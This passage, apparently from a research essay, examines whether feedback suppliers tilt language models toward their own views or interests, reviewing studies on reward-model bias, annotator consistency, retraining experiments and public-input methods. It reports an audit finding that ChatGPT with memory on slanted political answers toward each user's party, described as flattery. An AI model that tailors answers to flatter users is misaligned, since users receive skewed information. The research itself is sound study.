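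When researchers asked models to answer as a member of a particular group, most moved only a little closer to that group's views, and they still matched some groups better than others.

### When random answers look like agreement

The scores in the table suggest that these findings could also come from a model answering at random. If 90% of a second group agreed that landlords should set rents freely, 8% were unsure and 2% disagreed, a model that picks at random would score 0.56 against that group and 0.85 against the divided one. Someone comparing the two scores could conclude that the model shares the divided group's views, when it has no consistent view of its own.

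Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this happens often. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The models' choices depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and they tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population.

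The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Most of the apparent preferences disappeared, and the answers of models without further tuning were close to random. The groups that these models seemed to represent best were the ones whose answers were most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys that earlier researchers had used.

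This objection is serious, but it doesn't undermine all of Santurkar and colleagues' findings. They also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, and their results held. Random guessing doesn't easily explain why a model would put 99% of its probability on one answer. And many census questions ask about the respondent, such as whether they gave birth in the past year, so a model's arbitrary answers are unsurprising. The objection seems strongest for the untuned models, so their supposed resemblance to poorer and more moderate Americans is less convincing than the tuned models' resemblance to liberals.

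### The opinions of reward models

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same score to reward models, one step earlier in the process. If suppliers' preferences enter a model through the reward model, they should be detectable there. Yang had seven publicly available reward models rate every possible answer to 493 of the Pew questions, then converted the ratings into percentages with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options.

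How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was, but the models tended to rank the groups similarly. Yang found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

But the best match was with people from the American South and people with less schooling. People with family incomes under $30,000 were also a closer match than several religious groups and people with strong political views. This is nearly the opposite of the wealthy, educated profile that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models.

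Some of these rankings are more reliable than others:

| Trait | Rank correlation between reward models |
|---|---|
| **Income** | 0.91 |
| **Political party** | 0.83 |
| **Age** | 0.80 |
| **Region** | 0.45 |
| **Education** | 0.42 |
| **Ethnicity** | 0.30 |

The seven models agreed closely about income, party and age, but much less about region and education. The finding about Southerners with less schooling therefore depends on two of the traits on which the models differed most.

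### Why the two results disagree

The two studies examined different models trained on different feedback. Yang's seven models came from open projects. At least one of them, Starling, was trained on the judgments of an AI model, so there is no reason to expect it to reflect the preferences of OpenAI's contractors.

They also measured different things. Santurkar and colleagues looked at answers, which combine the effects of pre-training and feedback, while Yang looked at scores, which a developer would still have to use in training. The method of converting scores to percentages can make a big difference. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Yang's method turns these into 37%, 33% and 30%, which is close to an even split and would match almost any divided group. If a developer used the same scores to train a model that started with no preference, and set the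 penalty coefficient β to 0.1, the trained model would give the answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The trained model could easily resemble a different group than the reward model did.

The format of the questions could matter too. Santurkar and colleagues had models choose an answer by its letter, whereas Yang had reward models score the full text of each answer. Yang tested one question and found that the format did not change the ranking of the answers, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

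Yang's reward models resemble Santurkar's untuned models, possibly because developers usually build a reward model from a pre-trained language model. Some of the reward model's leanings may come from that starting point, and the feedback may add less than one would expect. The two studies can't settle this. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with and without feedback but didn't have the reward models, while Yang had the reward models but no measurements from before and after the feedback. A better test would follow a single developer's model through every stage of training.

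### Political slant in 2026

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews research on political slant and reports that most of it finds language models lean left. It also cites work showing that models favour particular policies without a consistent ideology across subjects. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's generally liberal models were closer to conservatives on religion. A tilt on one subject is therefore poor evidence of a tilt on another.

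Researchers usually run these tests through an API, with no user history and without the instructions that a company adds to its commercial chatbot. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit that used real accounts instead. They belonged to 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races, and the audit took place in the last days before the November midterm elections. A browser extension asked each account the same political questions four times, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden.

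With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. That would move an answer from the 50th percentile of slant to about the 54th. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. These figures are preliminary, and the team expects to refine them.

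This small shift is closer to flattery than to capture, because Democrats and Republicans each got answers that leaned their own way. The answers could still share a common lean, which would appear in both memory settings and cancel out when CITP compared them. The judges could also miss a common lean if they were trained on feedback from similar people, because they might rate answers that shared their slant as neutral.

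People can also be grouped by age, gender and region instead of politics. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with raters from around the world who had judged offensive messages. They built a profile of each model from cases where it gave a message a rating that no human had given it, then compared that profile with each rater's. In most of their tests, the closest group was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, and the furthest was men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. About 29% of these women and 22% of these men were among the closest quarter of raters, compared with the 25% expected if group made no difference.

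The young African men were the largest of the groups compared, and Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group may not bring models closer to it. But these men rated messages for a test dataset, and nothing in the study indicates that the four models learned from their ratings, so we can't tell from it what would happen if the men had supplied the feedback. The results were also less stable when the researchers built the models' profiles from the same messages the annotators had rated, and one model was then closer than average to the young African men.

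### Averages that hide opposite tilts

An average score can look neutral because a model leans in opposite directions on different subjects. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found a clear example in tests of stereotypes. They gave reward models a short description of a person and two ways to continue it, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. A model without bias in either direction would prefer each kind about half of the time. Their results for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, work out as follows:

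| Type of stereotype | How often the model preferred the continuation that contradicted it |
|---|---|
| **Gender** | 36% |
| **Profession** | 42% |
| **Race** | 57% |
| **Religion** | 60% |
| **All together** | 49% |

The model favoured stereotypes about gender and work and avoided those about race and religion, so the overall figure makes it look fair. An opinion-match score averaged over 1,498 questions could hide a bias in the same way. If bankers' feedback affected only a model's answers about banks, it would barely change the average score on a survey that covered everything from guns to marriage.

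Developers can't count on generally better reward models to solve this. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward model quality, were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the family of language model a reward model was built from predicted its avoidance of stereotypes better than its RewardBench score did. This fits the idea that reward models inherit some of their leanings from pre-training, although models in the same family often also share feedback data.

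Different tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in the gender of their pronouns, yet in the other test it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that the researchers studied closely. Prompt wording also affected the results, and one model that had avoided stereotypes overall began to favour them when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text. Anyone looking for a tilt towards feedback suppliers should therefore use several tests chosen in advance, because it would be easy to find one that gave the desired result.

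### Do annotators mean what they say?

All of this assumes that people's judgments express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many do not. They draw on a long line of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a dataset they studied, one annotator showed no clear preference, rating the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the AI offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

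People also gave inconsistent answers to more serious questions. Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful it would be for an AI to help with 150 requests. Some of the requests meant much the same thing in different words. People usually gave such pairs similar ratings, but 17% of the time the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

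The less consistent half of the annotators rated the requests as about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, so these errors would not cancel out in a large dataset as random errors mostly would. A developer who removed inconsistent annotators to improve data quality would also make the model more cautious, perhaps without realizing it.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing these annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulations with panels of five people, the verdict changed for 17 of the dataset's 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew panels only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% figure may combine the two counts. Either way, the choice of whom to exclude changed a substantial number of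 verdicts.

The method used to identify inconsistent annotators also has a problem. It measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with that person's ratings in general. But the requests in a theme ranged from mild to dangerous, so someone who carefully distinguished between them could look less consistent than someone who gave everything about self-harm a high rating. Some of the "inconsistent" half may have been paying more attention to the details, in which case removing them would be a mistake.

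Annotators' backgrounds did not help predict who was inconsistent, so this kind of filtering is unlikely to remove one demographic group by accident. Li and colleagues did find that men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate requests as less harmful, while people who had experienced more online abuse tended to rate them as more harmful. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the requests explained 27%. For judgments of harm, at least, replacing one demographic group with another might change a model less than the debate about representation suggests.

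People who have no opinion on a question can shift influence from one group to another by answering it. When landlords and tenants each supply half of the comparisons about the worn carpet, the tenants' answer wins. If half of the tenants have never thought about deposits and choose at random, tenants as a whole pick the landlords' answer 31% of the time instead of 12%, and that answer wins with 52% of all comparisons. If half of the landlords also chose at random, the tenants' answer would win again. A group can therefore lose influence because its members are less interested in a question, even when it supplies its full share of the feedback.

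### From resemblance to capture

After all these checks, a model might still match landlords better than tenants. The cause could be the landlords' feedback, the model's pre-training text, or the rules its developer wrote. The match score would be the same in each case, and only retraining the model on different feedback could distinguish these causes.

The score doesn't directly compare the model with the people who supplied its feedback. Pew's groups are based on traits such as age, income and religion, so Santurkar and colleagues could say only that the model resembled the kind of people OpenAI had hired. A developer could make the direct comparison cheaply by having its annotators and hired experts fill in the same survey as the model. If the model matched them more closely than it matched other people of the same age, education and politics, that would be much stronger evidence of a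 connection.

A model that shares a group's opinions does not necessarily benefit that group. A model could agree with lawyers about religion, guns and the president and still tell tenants that they can handle a simple lease without a lawyer. Another could send too many people to lawyers even though it matched the general public on every survey question. To find out whether lawyers benefit, an investigator would have to examine the advice the model gives when legal fees are at stake and what happens to the people who follow it.

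## Testing whether the suppliers caused the tilt and gain from it

Carpenter and Moss use their definition of capture to set out what evidence an accusation of capture needs. The accuser has to state the public interest in a form that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards a special interest, and show that the special interest's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. An accuser who can show only some of this should claim only what that evidence supports.

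A motive does not prove that the suppliers caused the tilt. Carpenter and Moss write that if neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling days before the father was murdered, detectives would have good reason to look into the son but no grounds to convict him. Evidence about regulators often supports only suspicion, because nobody can rerun a decision without the lobbyists. A developer can retrain a model without one group's feedback and compare the results, so the cause of a tilt is easier to establish, at least in principle, in a model than in an agency.

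### Turning the test into measurements

Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the main definitions of the public interest, which include what democratic majorities repeatedly support and what economists calculate would make people best off. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose that Congress wrote into the law as a more practical benchmark. The nearest equivalent for a model is the developer's published account of how it should behave. This benchmark is weaker because a company can write and change the account by itself, while a statute must pass a legislature.

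Kwak cites another standard, from Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence. They call it capture when self-interested regulators choose policies that an informed public would not support. An investigator could apply this to a model by explaining the relevant facts to a random sample of people and asking which answer they would want. The investigator should write down whichever standard they choose before testing the model, or they will be tempted to pick one that the model fails.

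| Carpenter and Moss's test | Version for a model | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| **State the public interest so that others can refute it** | A standard for good answers on one subject | Ask informed members of the public, or compare costs and benefits |
| **Show a shift towards the special interest** | A gap between the model's answers and the standard, in the suppliers' favour | Swap the roles in a dispute, and count what the advice costs people |
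| **Show that the special interest caused the shift on purpose** | The suppliers' feedback caused much of the gap | Retrain the model without that feedback |

The last row drops the words "on purpose", because feedback capture does not require intent. The evidence about cause therefore has to be strong enough by itself, and it has to show how much of the gap the feedback explains:

share caused by the feedback = (gap with the feedback − gap without it) / gap with the feedback

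Suppose a model recommends a lawyer 12 percentage points more often than the standard allows. If the gap falls to four points when the developer leaves out the lawyers' feedback, that feedback caused two-thirds of the original gap.

Researchers who study cultural capture often don't require intent either. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, defines it as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the companies they regulate and push other views aside. The review also proposes 33 behavioural signs of cultural capture. Its definition is too broad for feedback capture, because it would cover a model that merely shared its suppliers' opinions.

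### Models tuned by different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether changing the raters changes the model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to write as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so the participants saw some very offensive material.

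The groups rated the same kind of material differently. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They tuned a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from both groups in a pair. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the finished models' answers. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

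| Feedback from | Compared with | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberals** | Conservatives | 5.0 percentage points more emotional awareness |
| **White participants** | Black participants | 4.7 points more emotional awareness |
| **Women** | Men | 3.4 points less toxicity |

All three differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence for the causal part of the capture argument, since the researchers changed the raters and the models changed with them. In each pair, the stricter group produced the model with the better score. For example, women noticed more toxicity, and the models tuned on their ratings were less toxic. One likely reason is that a lenient group marks fewer answers as bad, which gives the model less to learn from.

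The scores do not show whether each group got the model it wanted. The same AI judge marked every answer, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If its standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of liberals, a model that suited conservatives perfectly would still get a lower mark. The results also do not show that anyone gained, because a less toxic model may be better for men too.

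Ali and colleagues also checked whether feedback on one quality affected the other. Tuning on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness. Toxicity did not differ significantly when the emotional awareness ratings came from liberals instead of conservatives, or from White instead of Black raters. This is weak evidence against the fear that a group hired to judge one quality will change everything else about a model, because the researchers measured only two qualities and could have missed a small effect.

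### How the ratings are combined

Another of their experiments kept the same pool of raters and changed how the training data dealt with disagreement. This mattered a great deal, since people disagreed in about 85% of cases. Compared with the untuned models, toxicity fell by these amounts:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| **Keep every rating** | 24.2 points |
| **Average the ratings** | 22.9 points |
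| **Take the majority's rating** | 15.8 points |
| **Use one person's rating per answer** | 14.6 points |
| **Use only answers everyone agreed on** | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The difference was 8.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for replacing male raters with female raters. How the developer combined the ratings affected toxicity more than who gave them did.

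Some of the advantage of keeping every rating could come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings on average. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests that majority voting does worse mainly because it discards the minority's opinion.

These figures measure how toxic the models were, and a developer could reduce toxicity for everyone without making a model fairer between groups. But majority voting can also affect fairness. In the town where landlords supply 80% of the comparisons, their answer about the worn carpet wins 61% of individual judgments. If the developer asks three randomly chosen suppliers each time and keeps only the majority's choice, the landlords' answer wins 66% of the time. Voting therefore adds to the advantage of a group that already supplies too much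 of the feedback.

The experiments used small models, prompts on a single subject and raters from two rich countries. They show that a group's feedback can affect a model, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large commercial model trained on many more kinds of data.

### Changing the mixture of opinions

Replacing a whole group is an extreme change. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture gradually. They took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They then built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set.

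On questions covered in training, the models' answers exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The effect was weaker on other questions, where the answers changed with the mix of data mainly when one group's share was between 30% and 70%. It was also weaker when the models reasoned before answering, although their answers still leaned towards whichever group had supplied more data.

The order of training mattered too. Further supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, could remove an existing tilt if the new examples were balanced. DPO on balanced data left most of the tilt in place, and the researchers needed data with a clear majority for the other party to bring a strongly Democratic or Republican model back to the middle. Some sequences that included group relative policy optimization, a type of reinforcement learning, could not restore the balance of certain models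 with any mixture of data.

A tilt can also spread to models that were never trained on the feedback. Liu and colleagues asked tilted models 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired some of the tilted models' political, educational or religious leaning, even when the two came from different developers.

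The training data in these experiments was direct answers to opinion polls. Commercial annotators rarely judge anything so explicit, so the amounts are a poor guide to ordinary feedback. The persistence of the tilt matters more here, because it means a developer can't find out what a group contributed by adding balanced data at the end.

### Values inherited from pre-training

A model could also resemble its suppliers because of the text it was trained on before they gave any feedback. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

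Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built from Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". Earlier work compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama version scored "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest. The annotators can't have caused that difference, because both models learned from the same judgments.

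Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training, then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen had a similar gap with the Llama and Gemma models, which did not close even with roughly 100,000 comparisons. The test is narrow because it uses only one-word answers, but it shows that a reward model's values don't come only from the people who supplied its feedback.

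Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how much one set of judgments changed a reward model. They compared a small open model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published. Its agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%. In the remaining 26% of pairs, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher, and in 8% it had agreed with the human choice before training but no longer did.

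Earlier training explains only part of this resistance. Where the reward model disagreed with the annotators both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice as the annotators only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed with them throughout. So some of the human choices may have been mistakes or close calls. A before-and-after comparison can show the effect of a whole dataset, but not which of the people behind it were responsible.

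### Example answers and written rules

Suppliers who write example answers may have more influence than those who compare answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, repeatedly asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, during training. The examples the models imitated had a large and early effect on their answers. One small Llama model learned from real conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, and its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When the same model learned from artificial examples instead, that share hardly changed, and its share of answers in favour of immigration rose by 15 points.

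Preference training usually changed the models less. In a standard dataset, the preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar positions, so choosing between them taught the model little about which position to take. But two of the three methods that Bhatia and colleagues tried made answers on climate change 20 and 27 points more supportive. Preference training could reshape the models' values when the researchers built comparisons between answers with opposed positions.

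These findings limit when capture through comparisons is likely. Landlords can't teach a model to favour landlords if both answers they compare favour tenants. The findings also make the people who write example answers, including hired experts, a more likely source of influence than you would expect from their numbers. If the examples come from an older model, the people who trained that model may have influenced the new one.

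The developer's written rules are another possible cause, and replacing the annotators would not reveal their effect. To separate the two, a developer could train four versions of a model. The table gives invented figures for how often each version tells a tenant to see a lawyer about a simple lease:

| | Current rules | Rules that don't mention lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers grade the answers** | 60% | 50% |
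| **Tenants grade the answers** | 55% | 30% |

Under the current rules, replacing the lawyers changes the figure by only five points, so a critic should mainly blame the rules. Without a rule on the subject, the choice of graders changes the figure by 20 points. A developer that tested only the current rules could wrongly conclude that its annotators' preferences would never matter.

### Retraining without one group

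The most informative experiment would leave out or replace one group of suppliers and keep everything else the same. The research on rival causes suggests how to do it:

1. Start from a copy of the model saved before it learned from any of the group's feedback, since later training may not remove the effect.
2. Train one version on all the feedback and another without the group's feedback.
3. Train a third version after removing the same number of judgments at random, to measure the effect of having less data.
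4. Train a fourth version in which new people judge the same answers under the same instructions.
5. Replace any AI grader that learned from the group's earlier judgments.
6. Repeat the training several times, and with more than one pre-trained model, to measure how much the results vary by chance or with the starting point.
7. Compare the versions on questions chosen in advance, including subjects that the group never judged.

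The investigator also has to decide what counts as a group. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individual people would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Including a person's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, but identifying the individual improved them much more. For people whose ratings the model had not seen before, the demographic details barely helped.

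An experiment that replaces one demographic group with another might therefore mostly measure the tastes of the individuals who took part. Researchers can check for this by replacing some of the landlords with other landlords. If that changes the model as much as replacing them with tenants does, the difference has little to do with being a landlord. Profession, income source or a stake in the subject may also define groups better than age or race, because the theory of capture is about interests.

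Only the developer can run the full experiment on a commercial model, because outsiders have neither the feedback nor the saved copies. If the developer has recorded who made each judgment, leaving out a group requires computing time but no new feedback. Replacing a group is affordable if its members don't need special knowledge. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, or roughly $1.10 per rated answer. Experts cost more. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid former bankers, 10,000 comparisons taking five minutes each would cost $125,000.

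Repeating the later training of a leading model several times would probably cost far more than collecting the feedback. A developer could use a smaller model instead, as long as it checked the main result on a large one. Testing the trained models is comparatively cheap, because an investigator needs only about 1,600 independent answers from each version to tell a 50% rate from a 55% rate with reasonable confidence. Academics can run the same experiment on open models, which would show what is possible but not what happened in ChatGPT or Claude.

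### Swapping the roles

Retraining could show that lawyers' feedback had changed a model, but not that lawyers gained from the change. A better test of whether they gained uses a dispute in which a lawyer could be on either side.

For example, a lawyer estimates that drafting a contract for a plumber will cost $1,500, the work takes longer, and the bill comes to $2,000. In the other version, a plumber gives a lawyer the same estimate for repairing a bathroom and sends the same bill. Someone with no connection to either of them asks the model who is right. The invented results below show why both versions are necessary:

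| | Sides with the lawyer who sent the bill | Sides with the lawyer who received the bill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that favours whoever sent the bill** | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| **Model that favours lawyers** | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

Over both versions, the first model treats the two professions equally, but it looks biased towards lawyers if the investigator uses only the version in which the lawyer sends the bill. The second model sides with lawyers 7.5 points too often. Having an outsider ask the question keeps flattery from affecting the result. The investigator should choose disputes in which the law treats both professions alike.

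The model might favour anyone with a prestigious job, whoever supplied its feedback. To check, the investigator could replace the lawyer with an architect, assuming that no architects graded the model's answers. If the model favours architects just as much, the lawyers' feedback is probably not the reason. The investigator could test this more directly by running the same disputes on a version retrained without the lawyers' feedback. A fall in the average from 57.5% to about 50% would show that the feedback caused the favouritism.

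Even this is only evidence of a likely gain, because the disputes are imaginary and no lawyer is paid to handle them. To measure an actual gain, a developer could randomly give people with real disputes one version or the other, then ask what they paid and whether the advice turned out well.

### Do models refer people to professionals too often?

Stigler saw occupational licensing as a way for professions to keep out competitors. The closest parallel would be a model that sends people to its graders' professions more often than is good for those people. This could happen if graders simply preferred answers that end by recommending someone in their own profession.

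To test this, the investigator needs a standard for when a referral is worthwhile. A simple one is:

chance of a serious problem × loss the professional would prevent > cost of the professional

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to check a lease, and the check saves the tenant $4,000 if the lease has a serious problem. The check is worthwhile on average if the chance of such a problem is above 7.5%. If the chance is 3%, the check saves an average of $120, so a tenant who follows advice to hire the lawyer loses an average of $180. A cautious tenant might still pay for peace of mind, and another might not have $300 to spare. The investigator should therefore also ask informed tenants whether they would want the check, and should count the times the model fails to recommend a lawyer to a tenant who needs one.

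A high rate of needless referrals would have several possible explanations, and each predicts a different result from retraining:

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| **The pre-training text is full of advice to see a professional** | The model already refers people too often before it receives feedback |
| **The company's rules favour caution** | Referrals fall when the rules change, whoever grades the answers |
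| **Professionals overestimate the risk because they see the cases that went wrong** | Referrals fall when laypeople grade, but not when retired professionals do |
| **Professionals prefer answers that bring them work** | Referrals fall when equally trained people with nothing to gain do the grading |

The last two explanations could both be feedback capture, but they need different remedies. Better statistics could help professionals who overestimate risk, while a preference for answers that bring in work would call for graders with no stake in the outcome.

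One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that a developer wants its chatbot to be useful, and people may stop using one that keeps sending them elsewhere. Another is that many of the experts who train models are out of work in their own field, so they may have little to gain from extra clients. OpenAI asks its physicians to point out answers that should push people harder to seek care. The hypothesis would predict this, but a conscientious doctor would also point out such answers if the model were missing dangerous symptoms.

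The experiments by Ali, Liu and their colleagues measured toxicity, emotional awareness and opinions, so they do not show whether professionals' feedback increases referrals. In a small direct test, lawyers in private practice and retired lawyers could grade the same answers about leases. Researchers would then tune one copy of an open model on each group's grades and count how often each copy refers tenants to a lawyer without good reason.

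## Institutions that could limit capture

If a developer ran that test and found that practising lawyers' feedback made its model send too many tenants to lawyers, it would have no obligation to hire different graders or disclose the result. Proposed remedies range from surveys of the public to government purchasing rules. Each could also be captured, usually by whoever runs it or has the most time to take part.

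### Collective Constitutional AI

If feedback comes from too narrow a group, the obvious remedy is to ask a broader one. In 2023 Anthropic did this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes gathering people's opinions on the values a model should have and then training a model on them.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

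The researchers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into groups according to how they voted, and found two. Each statement then got a score:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that was equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. Suppose landlords make up 80% of a panel, and 95% of landlords but only 10% of tenants want the model to take the landlord's side when the law is unclear. The proposal has 78% support overall, but it fails because its score is only 0.095 (0.95 × 0.10). As long as the software puts tenants in a separate group, landlords gain nothing from their larger numbers, as they would if all the responses were pooled.

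The tenants' opposite proposal would also fail. A constitution made this way leaves out the questions that divide people most, and the model's answers to those questions still depend on its pre-training and annotators.

Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. People who chatted with both models noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

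Public input changed the model with almost no loss of ability, but it replaced only the written principles. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human comparisons, so the annotators kept their influence over what counts as a useful answer.

The organizers could have captured this process more easily than any participant. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and moderation left only 275 statements in all. Most of the rejected statements were presumably repetitive or unusable, but some rejections required judgment. The organizers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. An AI agent with an email account can, so the proposal would deserve a vote today. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, which lets others check such decisions.

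Anthropic was not bound by the result. It later added one of the public's principles, on disability, to the constitution for Claude 3. The 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), mentions no public panel in its acknowledgements. Anthropic has also begun asking far more people much broader questions. It surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and found that 64% were afraid of job losses (Anthropic, 2026). Such findings may help a company set priorities, but they are too general to determine how a model should answer a tenant.

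### PRISM

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, came from a research project, so no company's rules were at stake. Its participants were the 1,500 crowdworkers whose wishes Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. They filled in a survey, then talked with a range of language models and rated the answers. They all spoke English, and the British and American samples matched the census. Researchers can link the ratings to the survey answers to compare groups of people instead of pooling them.

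PRISM also let people explain what they wanted in their own words, which a choice between two answers does not allow. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Participants disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. But these were first thoughts, since the answers averaged 40 words and the typical participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes.

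Someone also has to interpret such answers. When two researchers independently sorted a sample of them by the values they expressed, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a developer turned free text like this into rules, whoever sorted the answers would have a lot of influence over the rules.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI started from particular cases instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

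The participants agreed with this AI ranker about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranker had been trained on earlier data on human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore show that the participants shared the views of earlier feedback suppliers, rather than that they agreed with the text of the Model Spec.

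To find rule changes that would narrow the gaps, OpenAI had a model propose some and a researcher read the comments. Its internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company did not adopt requests for tailored political content and for erotica.

There was a good argument for caution about politics, because participants judged one answer at a time, and a person who sees no harm in one tailored message might object to a million of them. But OpenAI could have explained this to the participants and asked them again. It did not check its final proposals with them, and it was less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority.

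The same participants also produced a set of rubrics. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In the full version, a criterion counts for

average rating × (number of people who rated it)<sup>1/4</sup>

Participants never saw one another's additions, so each addition has only one rating, from its author. An addition that its author rates 10 counts for 10, as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. This gives unusual opinions a chance, but it would also give an opportunity to anyone who wanted to push one.

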